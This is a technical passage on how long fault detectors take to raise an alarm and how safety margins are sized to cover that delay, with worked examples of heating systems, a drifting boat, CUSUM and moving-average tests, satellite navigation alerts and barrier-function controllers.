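Harirchi and Ozay consider systems that switch between modes, such as a heating pump that is on or off, and that follow linear equations with an added constant in each mode. For a given T, a computer searches for a counterexample, which is a healthy motion and a faulty motion of length T with the same commands and measurements. The unknowns are both sequences of states, the noise in each, and yes-or-no variables that select one mode of each model at every step. A large constant relaxes the equations of the other modes, so only those of the selected modes apply. The search is therefore a *mixed-integer linear program*, a standard type of problem with fast solvers. If the solver finds a counterexample, T is too short, and the computer tries T + 1. The first T without a counterexample is the answer.

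Their example is a building in which two pumps send warm water through two concrete slabs that heat four rooms, and the fault is a valve stuck halfway. Sensors measure all six temperatures every 5 minutes with an error of at most 0.05 degrees, and the outside temperature may vary by half a degree either way. The computer found T = 8 in 36.57 seconds, while an earlier method based on a logic solver needed 10,008 seconds. In a simulated run, the valve stuck at sample 51 and the alarm sounded at sample 53. An alarm can often come well before the limit, as it did here, but a margin calculation still has to use T = 8.

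T depends heavily on which sensors are used. In a separate comparison, Harirchi and Ozay give T = 6 for the same six sensors, without explaining the difference from 8. With both slab sensors removed and only the four room sensors left, T rose above 100 samples, or more than eight hours. With one slab sensor and two room sensors, it was 7. A designer who is short of margin may therefore gain more from one well-placed sensor than from a faster fallback.

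The search over T may never end, because some faults have no finite T. Harirchi and Ozay prove a stopping rule for the simplest case, in which each model has one mode and there are no commands, noise or disturbances. If the system has n states and a counterexample still exists at T = 2n + 1, one exists at every T.

When there is noise, Harirchi, Yong and Ozay offer only a rule of thumb. Their *distinguishability index* measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the noise in the two motions must differ to make the measurements identical. The index rises as T grows. If it levels off below 1, a finite T is unlikely to exist. This happens at about T = 5 in one of their examples, and they suggest reducing the noise with better sensors or vibration isolation.

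### Waiting to learn which fault it is

A fallback that works after every fault can start at the alarm. If the right response depends on the fault, the system must also wait for *isolation*, which means identifying which fault occurred. In Harirchi and colleagues' method, the detector tests the data after the alarm against every fault model in parallel until only one fits. They compute a length for each pair of faults in the same way as T. The isolation delay is at most the larger of the fault's own T and the longest length for any pair that includes it.

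They apply this to an air-conditioning system that takes a sample every ten minutes:

| Fault | Detection within | Isolation within |
|---|---|---|
| Fan at half speed | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Chilled-water pump stuck at half speed | 80 minutes | 160 minutes |
| Humidity sensor with a constant error | 160 minutes | 160 minutes |

The slow step in diagnosing a pump fault is distinguishing it from a humidity sensor fault. A response specific to pump faults would have to wait twice as long as a general one, and the safety margin would have to cover the extra time.

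### While the data still fit the model

For small faults, a limit on the delay can be a poor guide to the danger, because a slower leak can take longer to detect while the undetected loss hardly changes. A leak of 0.001 per step is certain to be detected only after 202 readings, but by then the tank has lost only about 0.2 units. The leak of 0.05 loses almost as much before its sixth reading.

The same idea applies more generally when the sensors measure the whole state exactly. Each new measurement then determines the disturbance that would explain the last step under the model. If that disturbance has been within its bound at every step, the model allows the recorded motion, and the safety proof covers it whatever its cause. The system is therefore still inside the invariant set, even if the mismatch began long ago. Margin is needed only from the first step that requires a disturbance outside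 the bound until the fallback takes effect.

Mitsch and Platzer prove a version of this for the ModelPlex checks. If the invariant held at the previous sample and the check passes, the invariant holds at the current sample. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes the result as a safety proof for the real system that combines the earlier proof about the model with evidence the monitors collect during operation.

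The machine with the failing actuator shows what the argument is worth. While healthy, it halves its deviation e at each step, give or take 0.5, so with exact readings the check is

|e(k+1) − 0.5 e(k)| ≤ 0.5

Suppose the actuator has failed and the deviation is 0.8. The 10% growth takes it to 0.88, and a disturbance of −0.2 brings it to 0.68. A healthy machine would also have reached 0.68 with a disturbance of 0.28, so the check passes. As long as the check keeps passing, the deviation stays within the healthy range of 1.0.

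The first step to fail the check therefore starts from a deviation of at most 1.0. From there the machine can run for 9 steps without exceeding its limit of 10. The first of these sets off the alarm, which leaves 8 for the reaction.

The failure may have gone unnoticed for a thousand steps before that. It isn't T-detectable for any T, because a machine exactly at its set point with no disturbance looks the same whether the actuator works or not. The 9 steps are enough for any reaction of up to 8 steps if they are counted from the first inconsistent step. A designer who counted them from the onset of the failure would conclude that no detector is fast enough.

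### Where this argument breaks down

Real sensors are noisy, so data that fit the model prove only that some admissible motion explains them, and the true motion may be different. Suppose the detector's readings can be off by up to 0.4, while the controller still acts on the true deviation. An admissible motion stays within 1.0, so a reading as high as 1.4 can still fit the model. The true deviation can be another 0.4 above that reading and therefore reach 1.8 without an alarm.

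The true deviation can grow larger if the detector compares only consecutive pairs of readings. Each reading can then exceed half the previous one by up to 1.1 without being flagged, with 0.5 coming from the disturbance and 0.6 from the two sensor errors. Repeated steps of this kind can bring the readings up to 2.2 and the true deviation up to 2.6.

| Readings and check | Largest deviation without an alarm | Steps the machine can tolerate from there |
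|---|---|---|
| Exact readings | 1.0 | 9 |
| Error up to 0.4, whole history checked | 1.8 | 8 |
| Error up to 0.4, only consecutive pairs checked | 2.6 | 7 |

Mitsch and Platzer derive a general limit for pairwise checks. With a sensor error of up to Δ, the true value can depart from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1) after n steps that all pass, and this limit grows indefinitely with n. In their example, an aircraft measures the speed of another aircraft. The true speed should stay at 0.5, and the sensor error is at most 0.1. The speed starts to drift at time 6, but the pairwise check doesn't fail until time 8.

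Their remedy is to carry forward the range of true values consistent with all readings so far. In the tank example, the readings 4.95, 5.05 and 5.18 pass every pairwise check, but no level is consistent with all three. The controller must also be safe for every true value consistent with a reading, which by itself requires a margin of Δ.

Unmeasured states are a bigger problem, because the data may not limit them at all. In the heated building without slab sensors, the room temperatures can fit the healthy model for more than eight hours while water flows through the valve at half the proper rate. If an unmeasured state matters for safety, the designer needs a limit on how far it can deviate from the model's prediction while the measurements still fit the model. Without that limit, the margin has to cover the full delay from the onset of the fault to its detection.

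The argument also fails if the detector averages residuals over several steps. To reduce noise, a detector might average the residuals of five steps and sound the alarm when the average exceeds 0.5. A fault that jolts the machine by 2.5 once every five steps never triggers this alarm, but the deviation repeatedly reaches about 2.6. The safety proof assumes a bound on each step, so the detector has to test each step.

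The proof must also cover every disturbance that the detector accepts. If engineers raise the alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 to allow for rough conditions but don't redo the proof, the deviation can reach 1.6 unnoticed. If the proof covers only typical disturbances, or those in a test set, the deviation can likewise exceed the proven bound unnoticed. The same can happen if the detector uses a simplified check. Harirchi and Ozay note that some earlier detectors enclose the possible outputs in a larger set that is easier to compute. These detectors still raise no false alarms, but they can accept data that no admissible motion explains.

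### Mismatches that ordinary operation never reveals

Some faults can't be detected until the system uses the faulty part. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) uses the standard example of a burnt-out light bulb that nobody has tried to switch on. Harirchi and Ozay study a valve that closes properly but opens only halfway. While the valve's pump is off, the building behaves exactly as it would without the fault, so no finite T bounds the detection delay.

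They restore a guarantee by counting the delay only from when the faulty mode is active, and again find T = 8. In their simulation, the fault is present from the start, but the detector raises no alarm until sample 31, when the pump first runs.

Feedback control can hide a fault too. Massa and Paulson, in *Optimal Input Design for Guaranteed Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems*, note that the controller's corrections often make it harder to tell which fault, if any, fits the measurements. For example, a cooling system that has lost some of its capacity may still hold the right temperature by running harder.

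Harirchi and Ozay argue that a fault with no visible effect may not matter much in operation. That is reasonable for a valve that nobody opens, but not for brakes. When a car is rolling straight ahead on ice, the consistency argument correctly shows that the car is safe at that moment. But the proof also relies on the car being able to brake later, and the data don't show whether it can. If a system will need a capability in an emergency that the data haven't shown, the designer must either assume the worst about it or test it beforehand.

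### Probing inputs

Such a test needs a command to which the healthy and the faulty system respond differently. *Set-based state estimation and fault diagnosis of linear discrete-time descriptor systems* (2020) gives the formal condition. Each model has a set of outputs that a sequence of commands could produce under admissible noise. The sequence is a *separating input* if no two of these sets overlap. The measured output then fits at most one model, and if it fits none, the real dynamics are not among the models considered.

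A braking command must be hard enough to separate a dry road from a slippery one. A car can brake at up to 9.0 metres per second squared on the dry road, where the friction coefficient μ is 0.92, but only at 3.9 on the slippery road, where μ is 0.4. A command of 3 produces the same deceleration on both, so it can't separate them. A command of 5 produces 5 on the dry road and 3.9 on the slippery one. If the measurement error is at most 0.5, readings are at least 4.5 on the dry road and at most 4.4 on the slippery one, so this command separates them.

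In *Input Design for Guaranteed Fault Diagnosis Using Zonotopes* (2014), Scott, Findeisen and colleagues compute the set of separating inputs for linear systems and choose the one that least disturbs the system's other goals. They describe the uncertainty with *zonotopes*, which are symmetric shapes that take little computation to add and transform, and find the best input with a mixed-integer quadratic program. The software library *ZETA* (2025) implements this kind of input design and also offers a linear version of the program. Raimondo, Braatz and Scott note that several methods either guarantee a diagnosis within a set time or establish that no suitable input exists, in which case the designer knows to change the sensors or the margin instead.

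Marseglia and Raimondo report that revising the test after each measurement improves results, but that the calculation can be too slow for many applications. Adjusting the detector can also help. In *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis*, Xu, Wan and colleagues (2024) choose the test signal together with the gain that sets how strongly the state estimate responds to new measurements.

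For nonlinear systems, the number of comparisons can be a serious obstacle. If any of three models may apply in each of five time intervals, there are 243 scenarios and 29,403 pairs of them to separate. If the fault can't change during the test, there are only three pairs. Massa and Paulson train a neural network to suggest promising inputs, then use reachability software to certify whether each input is safe and separates the models.

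### What a probe costs

A stronger test command separates the models more clearly but also moves the system further. The test must be safe whatever its result, so Massa and Paulson accept only inputs that keep the state within its limits under every fault scenario, including those in which the command has an unexpectedly large effect. Raimondo (2016) lists earlier methods that also impose limits on the state.

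In the failed-actuator example, suppose a second actuator pushes the machine away from its set point, and the detector checks whether the normal controller brings it back. From a deviation e, the healthy machine moves to within 0.5 of 0.5e, and the failed one to within 0.5 of 1.1e. These ranges are separate only if 0.6e is greater than 1, so the second actuator must push the machine more than 1.67 from its set point to guarantee that the detector can tell the two apart.

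A disturbance can shift the push by 0.5 in either direction, so its target has to be 2.17 and it may end at 2.67. From there the failed machine can run for 7 steps, compared with 9 in normal operation, so the probe leaves two fewer steps to react. With exact sensors, the probe isn't worthwhile for this machine, because the consistency argument already covers the hidden failure. A probe is worthwhile when the fault could disable something that the fallback needs.

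Probes also take time and need repeating. The car approaching an obstacle had a detection deadline of 1.15 seconds. Since its brakes need 0.3 seconds to build up force, a useful probe lasts perhaps 0.5 seconds. Grip may fall just too late for one probe to detect it, so the delay can be as long as the interval between the starts of two probes plus the length of one. To meet the deadline, a new probe would have to start every 0.65 seconds, so the car would be braking more than three quarters of the time. On the slippery road, each probe would also use all the available grip and leave none for steering. Slowing down in advance would be simpler. Periodic probing suits hazards that develop over minutes. Some controllers avoid separate probes by shaping their ordinary commands to aid detection.

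### Sampling gap, observation window and reporting time

T counts samples, but a margin calculation needs seconds. Damera and Baras (2026), in *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS 2 Robot Architectures*, derive a conversion for a monitor of robot software. ROS 2 is a software framework in which separate programs exchange messages, and their monitor checks whether the running programs and connections match the design. It doesn't test a dynamics model, but its delay has the same parts:

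detection delay ≤ δ + h + η

Here δ is the *observation window*, the time for which a departure must persist before the data show it reliably. The *sampling gap* h is the longest time between two samples, and η is the time from a sample to the published report. Suppose the departure starts at time a. The first sample at or after a + δ comes no later than a + δ + h, and the report follows within η, so the delay is at most δ + h + η. A departure that ends before that sample may go undetected.

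The same formula applies to a T-detectable fault. If samples arrive every τ seconds, T of them span (T − 1)τ, and the fault may begin up to τ before the first. The delay is therefore at most Tτ + η. For the heated building, this bound is 40 minutes plus the solver's computation time. For the car, with a sample every 0.1 seconds and 0.1 seconds of computation, T can be at most 10 to meet the 1.15-second deadline. The solver must also keep up with the samples, or η grows as unfinished searches accumulate.

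In the ROS 2 monitor, h is the length of one cycle, which is 5 seconds plus the time the monitor's queries take, and δ is the time the messaging software needs to register a change. Damera and Baras tested the monitor with three deliberate changes to the program that runs a robot's laser scanner. The monitor reported each change from its first cycle. The changes were already in place when the monitor started, so the tests confirm that it detects them but don't measure how long detection takes after a change occurs.

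Their proof also depends on complete observation. If a query fails to return a program, the program may be missing or the answer may be incomplete, so a careful monitor reports "unknown" instead of a fault. Damera and Baras show that if this uncertainty is never resolved, no finite limit on the delay follows, however often the monitor samples.

### Systems that change in discrete events

Many safety systems have no equations of motion, only states such as "battery low" and events that move the system between them. For such systems, Bozzano and colleagues, who design fault detectors for spacecraft, distinguish three kinds of alarm. An exact-delay alarm sounds exactly d steps after the fault. A bounded-delay alarm sounds within d steps of the fault, and only if the fault occurred within the last d steps. A finite-delay alarm sounds eventually, but with no fixed limit on the delay, so it can't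 support a margin calculation.

A detector can guarantee an alarm within d steps of every fault only if each fault is followed, within d steps, by a moment at which all runs with the same observations so far also contain the fault within the last d steps. If a fault-free run could have produced the same observations throughout those d steps, no detector can be both correct and on time. For permanent alarms, and for systems that can't run forever without an observable event, Bozzano and colleagues prove that some d exists exactly when the system meets the classical 1995 definition of *diagnosability*. They also give an algorithm that builds a suitable detector whenever one is possible.

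The running example is a device with two sensors, each with a generator and a backup battery. The batteries signal only when their charge passes 80%, 50% or 20%. With the generator off, a healthy battery of capacity 10 loses one unit per step and takes three steps to fall from 80% to 50%. A leaking one loses three units per step and takes one step. A detector needs a clock to tell the two apart, because both batteries send the same signals in the same order.

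Bozzano and colleagues use the battery's capacity to limit the delay of the power-supply alarm. A capacity of 10 gives a delay of at most 10 steps, after which the device switches to its other battery. This limit is right for a full battery powering one sensor. If the battery powers both sensors, it lasts 5 steps, and if it also leaks, it runs out in the third step. An alarm that meets its 10-step limit could then sound long after the sensors have lost power, so d has to be based on the fastest discharge that the design must survive.

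## What if the delay is known only in probability?

The detection delay has a guaranteed limit only if the sensor errors have a known bound. Engineers often model sensor noise with a Gaussian distribution instead, in which very large errors are rare but never impossible. Any record of readings is then possible even when the dynamics model is correct, so no record can prove the model wrong and no number of samples guarantees an alarm. The designer can still calculate the average delay and how often it exceeds the time the margin allows.

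Suppose a boat's model assumes still water, and once per second a sensor measures the sideways motion that the model doesn't explain. In still water this residual averages zero, with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 0.5 metres. Then a current starts to carry the boat sideways by 0.5 metres between readings. A single reading of 0.5 metres is weak evidence of a current, because still water produces one at least that large about one time in six. The detector therefore has to combine readings, even though the time the current began is unknown. Statisticians call this problem *sequential change detection*.

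### Adding up the evidence

The detector first asks how much more likely each reading r is with the current than without it. The logarithm of that ratio is the evidence for the current. For a shift of s and errors of standard deviation σ, it is

evidence(r) = (s / σ²) × (r − s/2)

For the boat this comes to 2r − 0.5, so a reading of 0.5 adds 0.5 and a reading of zero subtracts 0.5.

The *CUSUM* test, short for cumulative sum, goes back to work by E. S. Page in the 1950s. It keeps a running total of the evidence and resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative:

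W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + evidence(r(n)))

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold h. Readings of 0.1, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.2 take W to 0, 1.3, 1.6 and 0.7. Without the reset to zero, an hour in still water would leave a total of about −1,800, and evidence of a current would have to cancel all of it before the alarm could sound. The reset also means the onset need not be known. As *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) explains, the rule gives the same alarms as adding up the evidence since each possible onset and taking the largest total.

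The threshold controls false alarms. According to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), a threshold of h makes the mean number of steps to a false alarm at least e^h while the model is correct, so h = ln G is enough for a mean of at least G. This holds because the likelihood ratio has an average of one when the model is correct. A test that starts at a given step therefore has a chance of at most 1/G of ever reaching a ratio of G, and CUSUM in effect starts a new test at every step. For G = 10,000, the threshold is 9.2.

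### The average delay

Once the current has begun, each reading adds an average amount of evidence I, the *Kullback–Leibler information* per step. For a Gaussian shift it is

I = s² / (2σ²)

The alarm needs ln G units of evidence and receives I per step, so

mean detection delay ≈ ln(G) / I

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same law to language models. Its test signal provides an estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token, so with G = 100 the fastest possible detector needs about 1.3 tokens.

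The boat's readings supply 0.5 units per step, which gives a delay of about 18 steps. Halving the sensor's error from 0.5 metres to 0.25 would raise this to 2 units per step and cut the delay to a quarter, about 4.6 steps. With one reading per second, G = 10,000 means a false alarm about every three hours, which may be too many. Raising G to a million makes false alarms a hundred times rarer and lengthens the delay only from 18 steps to 28.

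No other detector can do much better than CUSUM. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, recounts his 1971 proof that ln(G)/I is the smallest possible worst-case mean delay in the limit of very rare false alarms, and that CUSUM attains it. Moustakides proved in 1986 that, for every G, CUSUM with its threshold set to give exactly that G has the smallest possible worst-case mean delay by Lorden's measure.

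Lorden's measure takes the worst onset time and the worst readings before it, and averages over the readings that follow. For CUSUM, the worst earlier readings are those that leave W at zero. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) notes that the resulting average delay is the same for every onset time, so an engineer can calculate it by starting W at zero when the change occurs. Pollak later proposed a milder measure, described in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), which also averages over the earlier readings. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (2026) proves a lower limit on the delay under Pollak's measure, and this limit holds at finite G.

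The simple law is an approximation. With the threshold at 9.2, a standard correction for Gaussian readings gives the boat a mean delay of about 19 steps and a mean time to a false alarm, G, of about 64,000 steps rather than 10,000. Lowering the threshold to 7.35 brings G back to 10,000 and shortens the mean delay to about 15 steps.

### Why a mean delay can't set the margin

A margin of 9 metres, which is the mean delay of 18 steps multiplied by 0.5 metres per step, would often be too small. Lorden's "worst case" covers only what happens before onset, and the delay still varies with the noise afterwards. With the threshold at 9.2, the boat's alarm comes later than its mean delay in about four runs out of ten, and takes more than 30 steps in about one out of ten.

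Tajer and Heydari's *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) examined this for a Gaussian shift as large as the noise, as in the boat's case. It calculated the chance that enough evidence arrives within a set time after onset. When that window was exactly ln(G)/I, the chance stayed at an intermediate level however rare the false alarms. With longer windows, it rose slowly towards certainty as G grew.

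The mean delay is even more misleading when drift accelerates. In the earlier failed-actuator example, the worst drift from the set point after N steps was 5 × (1.1^N − 1). If the delay is equally likely to be 10 or 26 steps, its mean is 18, and the drift after 18 steps is 22.8. But the drift is 8.0 after 10 steps and 54.6 after 26, which averages 31.3, so using the mean delay underestimates even the average drift.

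### Counting a late alarm as a miss

*Transient change detection* replaces the mean delay with a deadline. The name comes from short-lived changes, such as a brief underwater sound, but the method also suits lasting changes that do harm if nobody responds in time. *Reliable detection of transient change* (Nikiforov, 2024) lists drinking-water networks, power systems and navigation among the method's applications. *Two Strategies in Transient Change Detection* (Egea-Roca, Guépié and colleagues, 2022) states the criterion. An alarm that comes more than L samples into the change counts as a miss, and the aim is to minimize the probability of a miss at the worst onset time.

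The limit on false alarms changes as well. The average time to a false alarm is of little use to an operator whose trip lasts a few minutes, so researchers instead cap the probability of a false alarm within any period of a given length. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) calls this cap more convenient for safety-critical applications.

*Detecting a Suddenly Arriving Dynamic Profile of Finite Duration* (Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov, 2017) optimizes a CUSUM-type test for a criterion of this kind. The result is a *finite moving average* test, which adds up the evidence from only the last L readings. For the boat, this means adding up those readings and sounding the alarm when the sum is too large.

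With a deadline of 47 steps, the window holds 47 readings. In still water, their sum averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √47 = 3.43 metres. A threshold of 12.75 metres gives a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step, or at most 1% over any 100 steps. By the 47th step after onset, the window contains only readings taken in the current. Their sum averages 23.5 metres and has a 0.00085 probability of falling below the threshold. This is an upper limit on the chance of a miss, because an earlier window may already have set off the alarm.

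In general, if z is the threshold in standard deviations of the sum, here 3.72, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the limit is

P(late alarm) ≤ Φ(z − (s/σ) × √L)

A deadline of 18 steps, the mean delay from the CUSUM law, gives a 30% probability that detection comes too late. The table shows how long the deadline must be for smaller probabilities, and how far the boat drifts by then.

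| Allowed chance of a late alarm | Deadline with error 0.5 | Drift by then | Deadline with error 0.25 | Drift by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 steps | 13.0 m | 7 steps | 3.5 m |
| 1% | 37 steps | 18.5 m | 10 steps | 5.0 m |
| 0.1% | 47 steps | 23.5 m | 12 steps | 6.0 m |
| 1 in a million | 72 steps | 36.0 m | 18 steps | 9.0 m |

Going from 10% to 0.1% takes 21 more steps, and another factor of a thousand takes 25 more. High confidence is therefore practical if there is room for the first few dozen steps. The better sensor again reaches a given confidence in about a quarter of the time.

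Readings sometimes arrive in blocks, for example over a network. A simpler test then decides once per block, using only that block's readings. Egea-Roca and colleagues found that when false alarms must be very rare, the best block length is half the deadline. A change can begin just after a block starts, so a full block of changed readings is sure to end before the deadline only if blocks are no longer than that. The moving average uses about twice as much information before the deadline, and it performed better at all the low false-alarm rates they considered practical.

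Nobody has shown that the moving average is the best test for the worst-case criterion. Guépié and colleagues optimized only within a restricted class of tests. Tajer and Heydari found an exactly optimal test for a related average criterion, and compared it with older tests on a task with a deadline of two readings. For the boat's kind of shift, with false alarms about 100 steps apart, CUSUM detected the change in time in 9.9% of cases at the worst onset they tried, compared with 17.6% for a test that uses only the latest reading and 19.2% for the new test.

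CUSUM does badly here because two readings usually contain too little evidence to reach its threshold. In another of the paper's examples, the spread of the readings shrinks to a fifth of its original value, and no single reading can then favor the change by more than 5 to 1. Two readings therefore supply at most 2 × ln 5 = 3.2 units of evidence. A CUSUM that starts from zero with a threshold above 3.2 cannot meet the deadline, although its mean delay may look acceptable.

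Real mismatches are rarely constant shifts. *Sequential detection of an unknown transient change profile* (Nikiforov, 2025) extends the moving average test to changes whose course over time the designer doesn't know. *Sequential Detection of an Arbitrary Transient Change Profile by the FMA Test* covers changes that may reverse direction and gives a new upper bound on the false-alarm probability.

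### Satellite navigation's time to alert

Aviation requirements already combine a time limit for warnings with a limit on the probability of failure. EGNOS, a European network of ground stations and satellites, corrects GPS signals and warns aircraft when they become unreliable. The European Union's *Safety of Life for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) lists the longest permitted *time to alert* for each phase of flight. Over the ocean, the limit is 5 minutes, and the horizontal error limit is 7.4 kilometres. On a Category I precision approach, which brings an aircraft down to about 60 metres before the pilot must see the runway, the limits are 6 seconds and 40 metres. The probability of an integrity failure on such an approach must not exceed 2 in 10 million. An error counts as *hazardously misleading information* if it exceeds what the operation can tolerate and lasts beyond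 the time to alert.

Little of the 6 seconds is available for gathering evidence. Renazé, Bourga and colleagues break down the budget in *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*. The ground stations take one measurement per second, so the system may wait up to a second for the next measurement, then up to another second for the next broadcast slot. Transmitting the message takes a second, and the aircraft's display is allowed 0.8 seconds. These steps use up to 3.8 seconds, not counting any processing. They estimate that faster computers, wired links and more frequent measurements could reduce the total to 4 seconds, and that a new short alert message could bring it close to 2.5. As with a pressure trip in a process plant, the 6 seconds start when the position error exceeds its stated limit, not when the fault begins.

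Aircraft receivers can also check the satellites against one another. Egea-Roca and colleagues tested their methods on a simplified version of this check, with one reading per second and a deadline of 6 readings. They allowed a false-alarm probability of 2 in 100,000 per 150-second approach and a miss probability of 8 in 10,000. The moving average test met both limits for faults of at least 3.4 times the noise's standard deviation, and the block test met them for faults of at least 4.7 times. The smallest fault a test can reliably catch determines the error limit an operation has to tolerate, so a better test reduces the margin.

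### From a miss probability to a safety claim

Consider one trip of the boat. The margin covers the drift up to the deadline plus the reaction time, and the proof covers operation in still water. Harm is then possible in two ways. Either a current begins and the alarm comes too late, or the boat drifts faster than the designer assumed when calculating the margin. The probabilities combine as

P(harm) ≤ P(onset) × P(late alarm after an onset) + P(growth bound fails)

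The first term can use the worst-case miss probability because it bounds the miss probability for every onset time, and so also bounds the average over any distribution of onset times. For the moving average test, the bound holds whatever the readings before onset were, since the last window before the deadline contains none of them. An attacker who watched the detector and chose when to strike therefore could not raise the miss probability above this bound. If several mismatches can begin on one trip, their expected number replaces P(onset). A fallback that may fail or respond late needs another term.

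Suppose a current begins on one trip in 100, the chance of a late alarm is then 1 in 1,000, and the growth bound fails on one trip in 100,000. Late alarms and failures of the growth bound each add at most 1 in 100,000 to the chance of harm, so the total is at most 2 in 100,000. Extending the deadline from 47 to 72 steps would make the risk from late alarms a thousand times smaller, but it would only about halve the total, and the drift to allow for would rise from 23.5 to 36 metres. The designer would do better to find out how strong currents can get.

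A rule for GPS limits the first term as a whole. *M.C. for Am. to CAR ANS Part 6* (2019), a national aviation regulation, allows a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 per hour that a satellite's range error exceeds 4.42 times its broadcast accuracy bound without an alert within 10 seconds. The operator can comply with more reliable satellites, faster alerts or both. The European Union's document likewise combines the probability of a failure with the probability that a monitor detects it, and states that single faults are typically likely enough to require a monitor. If nobody knows how often a new machine's model will fail, the cautious choice is to set P(onset) to 1, which makes the claim depend entirely on the detector.

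The miss probability depends on the noise model. If the boat's sensor errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 metres instead of the assumed 0.5, the chance of missing the 47-step deadline rises from 0.09% to 0.45%. If each error carries over half of the previous one, with the same overall spread, the errors cancel less when summed and the chance of a miss rises to about 3%. False alarms also become far more frequent, which may reveal that the noise model is wrong before a real mismatch does. Tajer and Heydari caution that their exact guarantees generally don't hold when engineers estimate the distributions from data and ignore the uncertainty in those estimates.

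### The most damaging size of mismatch

So far the current has always been 0.5 metres per step. One might expect a stronger current to need more margin, but if nothing corrects the boat's position, the opposite is true over a wide range. The drift before the alarm is the shift multiplied by the delay:

drift ≈ s × ln(G) / I = 2σ² × ln(G) / s

A weaker current moves the boat more slowly, but the boat drifts farther before detection because the information per step falls with the square of the current's strength. With the noisier sensor and G = 10,000, the mean drift is about 9.2 metres for a current of 0.5 and 46 metres for a current of 0.1. The limit on the probability of missing the current within a fixed distance also rises. A current of 0.5 carries the boat 23.5 metres in 47 steps, which gives a limit of 0.1%. A current of 0.25 takes 94 steps to cover the same distance, but the limit is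 13% even with the extra readings.

Those figures assume a CUSUM tuned to the actual current. If it is tuned to 0.5, its total rises on average only when the current is above 0.25. If the true current is 0.1, the total tends to fall back to zero, and the mean delay is about 2,800 steps, in which the boat drifts 280 metres. Tuning the CUSUM to 0.1 brings the drift back to 46 metres, but it then takes about 51 steps to detect a current of 0.5, up from 18.

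*Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) applies this kind of tuning to a detector that can choose among several experiments but run only one at a time. Lubenia and Banerjee design for the least favorable distribution in each family of possible changes, and prove that this minimizes the worst average delay in the limit of rare false alarms. The review of Lorden's work describes a less conservative approach, in which the detector estimates the size of the change from earlier readings as it runs.

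Feedback changes which size of current is worst. Suppose an autopilot removes 10% of the boat's deviation at every step, and the model accounts for these corrections, so the residual still includes the full current. The deviation settles at ten times the current. A current of 0.1 can never push the boat more than 1 metre off course, so it doesn't matter whether it is detected.

| Current (metres per step) | Mean delay (steps) | Drift without correction | Drift with 10% correction |
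|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 461 | 46 m | 1.0 m |
| 0.25 | 74 | 18 m | 2.5 m |
| 0.5 | 18 | 9.2 m | 4.3 m |
| 0.62 | 12 | 7.4 m | 4.4 m |
| 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 m | 3.8 m |

The most damaging current in this case is about 0.6 metres per step. The autopilot absorbs weaker ones, and the detector detects stronger ones sooner. Testing only very weak and extreme currents would miss the worst case. If the designer replaces the mean delay with a deadline that allows a 0.1% chance of a late alarm, the worst current rises to about 1 metre per step and the drift to about 7 metres.

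Sufficiently strong currents are again the worst case, because the detector needs at least one step to raise an alarm. A current of more than 7 metres per step would use up that margin before the detector processed its first reading, so the designer's wider bound on the mismatch must exclude such currents.

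## How do controllers keep the margin free?

A margin protects a machine only if the controller leaves it unused in normal operation, even though using it would let the machine go faster. Some controllers use a barrier function to reserve a buffer at the edge of the safe set. Others plan ahead and reject any command that would leave them without a safe way out. Designs also differ in when they start counting the reserved time. If the count starts at the alarm, the margin covers only the reaction time, and the designer needs a separate reason to believe the alarm will come early enough.

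### A barrier function with a buffer

Ballotta and colleagues reserve margin for the p steps that the machine needs to switch to its fallback controller after an alarm. A *p-fault-tolerant set* contains states from which the machine takes at least p + 1 steps to reach the unsafe set, whatever faults and disturbances occur within their assumed bounds. If the alarm sounds while the machine is in this set, the fallback has at least p steps to take effect. The rest of the safe set is the *buffer set*, which the machine may enter during those steps.

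In the failed-actuator example, where the deviation must never exceed 10, the set for p = 5 contains deviations up to 4.31. The tightened safe set for a five-step delay had the same range, but those five steps included the detection delay, whereas p does not.

Many machines can't measure their whole state, so Ballotta and colleagues use a barrier function g of the measurements alone. g is negative inside the safe region, where the barrier function in the car's filter is positive, and zero at the region's edge. The p-fault-tolerant set consists of the states where g is at most −γ. For the failed actuator, g could be |e| − 10, and γ would be 5.69 with p = 5.

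To find γ, the designer compares how far faults can raise g with how far below zero it would otherwise be. In healthy operation without noise, the barrier function satisfies

g(k+1) ≤ (1 − a) g(k)

where a is a small positive constant. A machine that starts at −γ is therefore still at or below −(1 − a)^p γ after p healthy steps. If faults can raise g by at most F in that time, the machine stays in the safe region as long as

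γ ≥ F / (1 − a)^p

F is the size of the largest fault multiplied by a bound on how strongly faults affect g.

The detector watches the same function and sounds the alarm when g rises faster than a healthy machine would allow:

g(k+1) − g(k) > a |g(k)| − β

The correction β allows for noise. It is the sum of the bounds on sensor errors and disturbances, each multiplied by a constant that reflects how strongly that error or disturbance can change g. With a = 0.1 and β = 2, g may rise by up to 8 in one step from −100, but from −10 it has to fall by at least 1. The designer requires a slack of 2β in the noise-free model so that a healthy machine passes this test, because noise can use up one β and the test requires the other.

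As long as the readings pass, g stays below zero, so no fault can take the machine into the unsafe set without raising an alarm. A fault that doesn't push the machine towards that set raises no alarm, which avoids needless interruptions.

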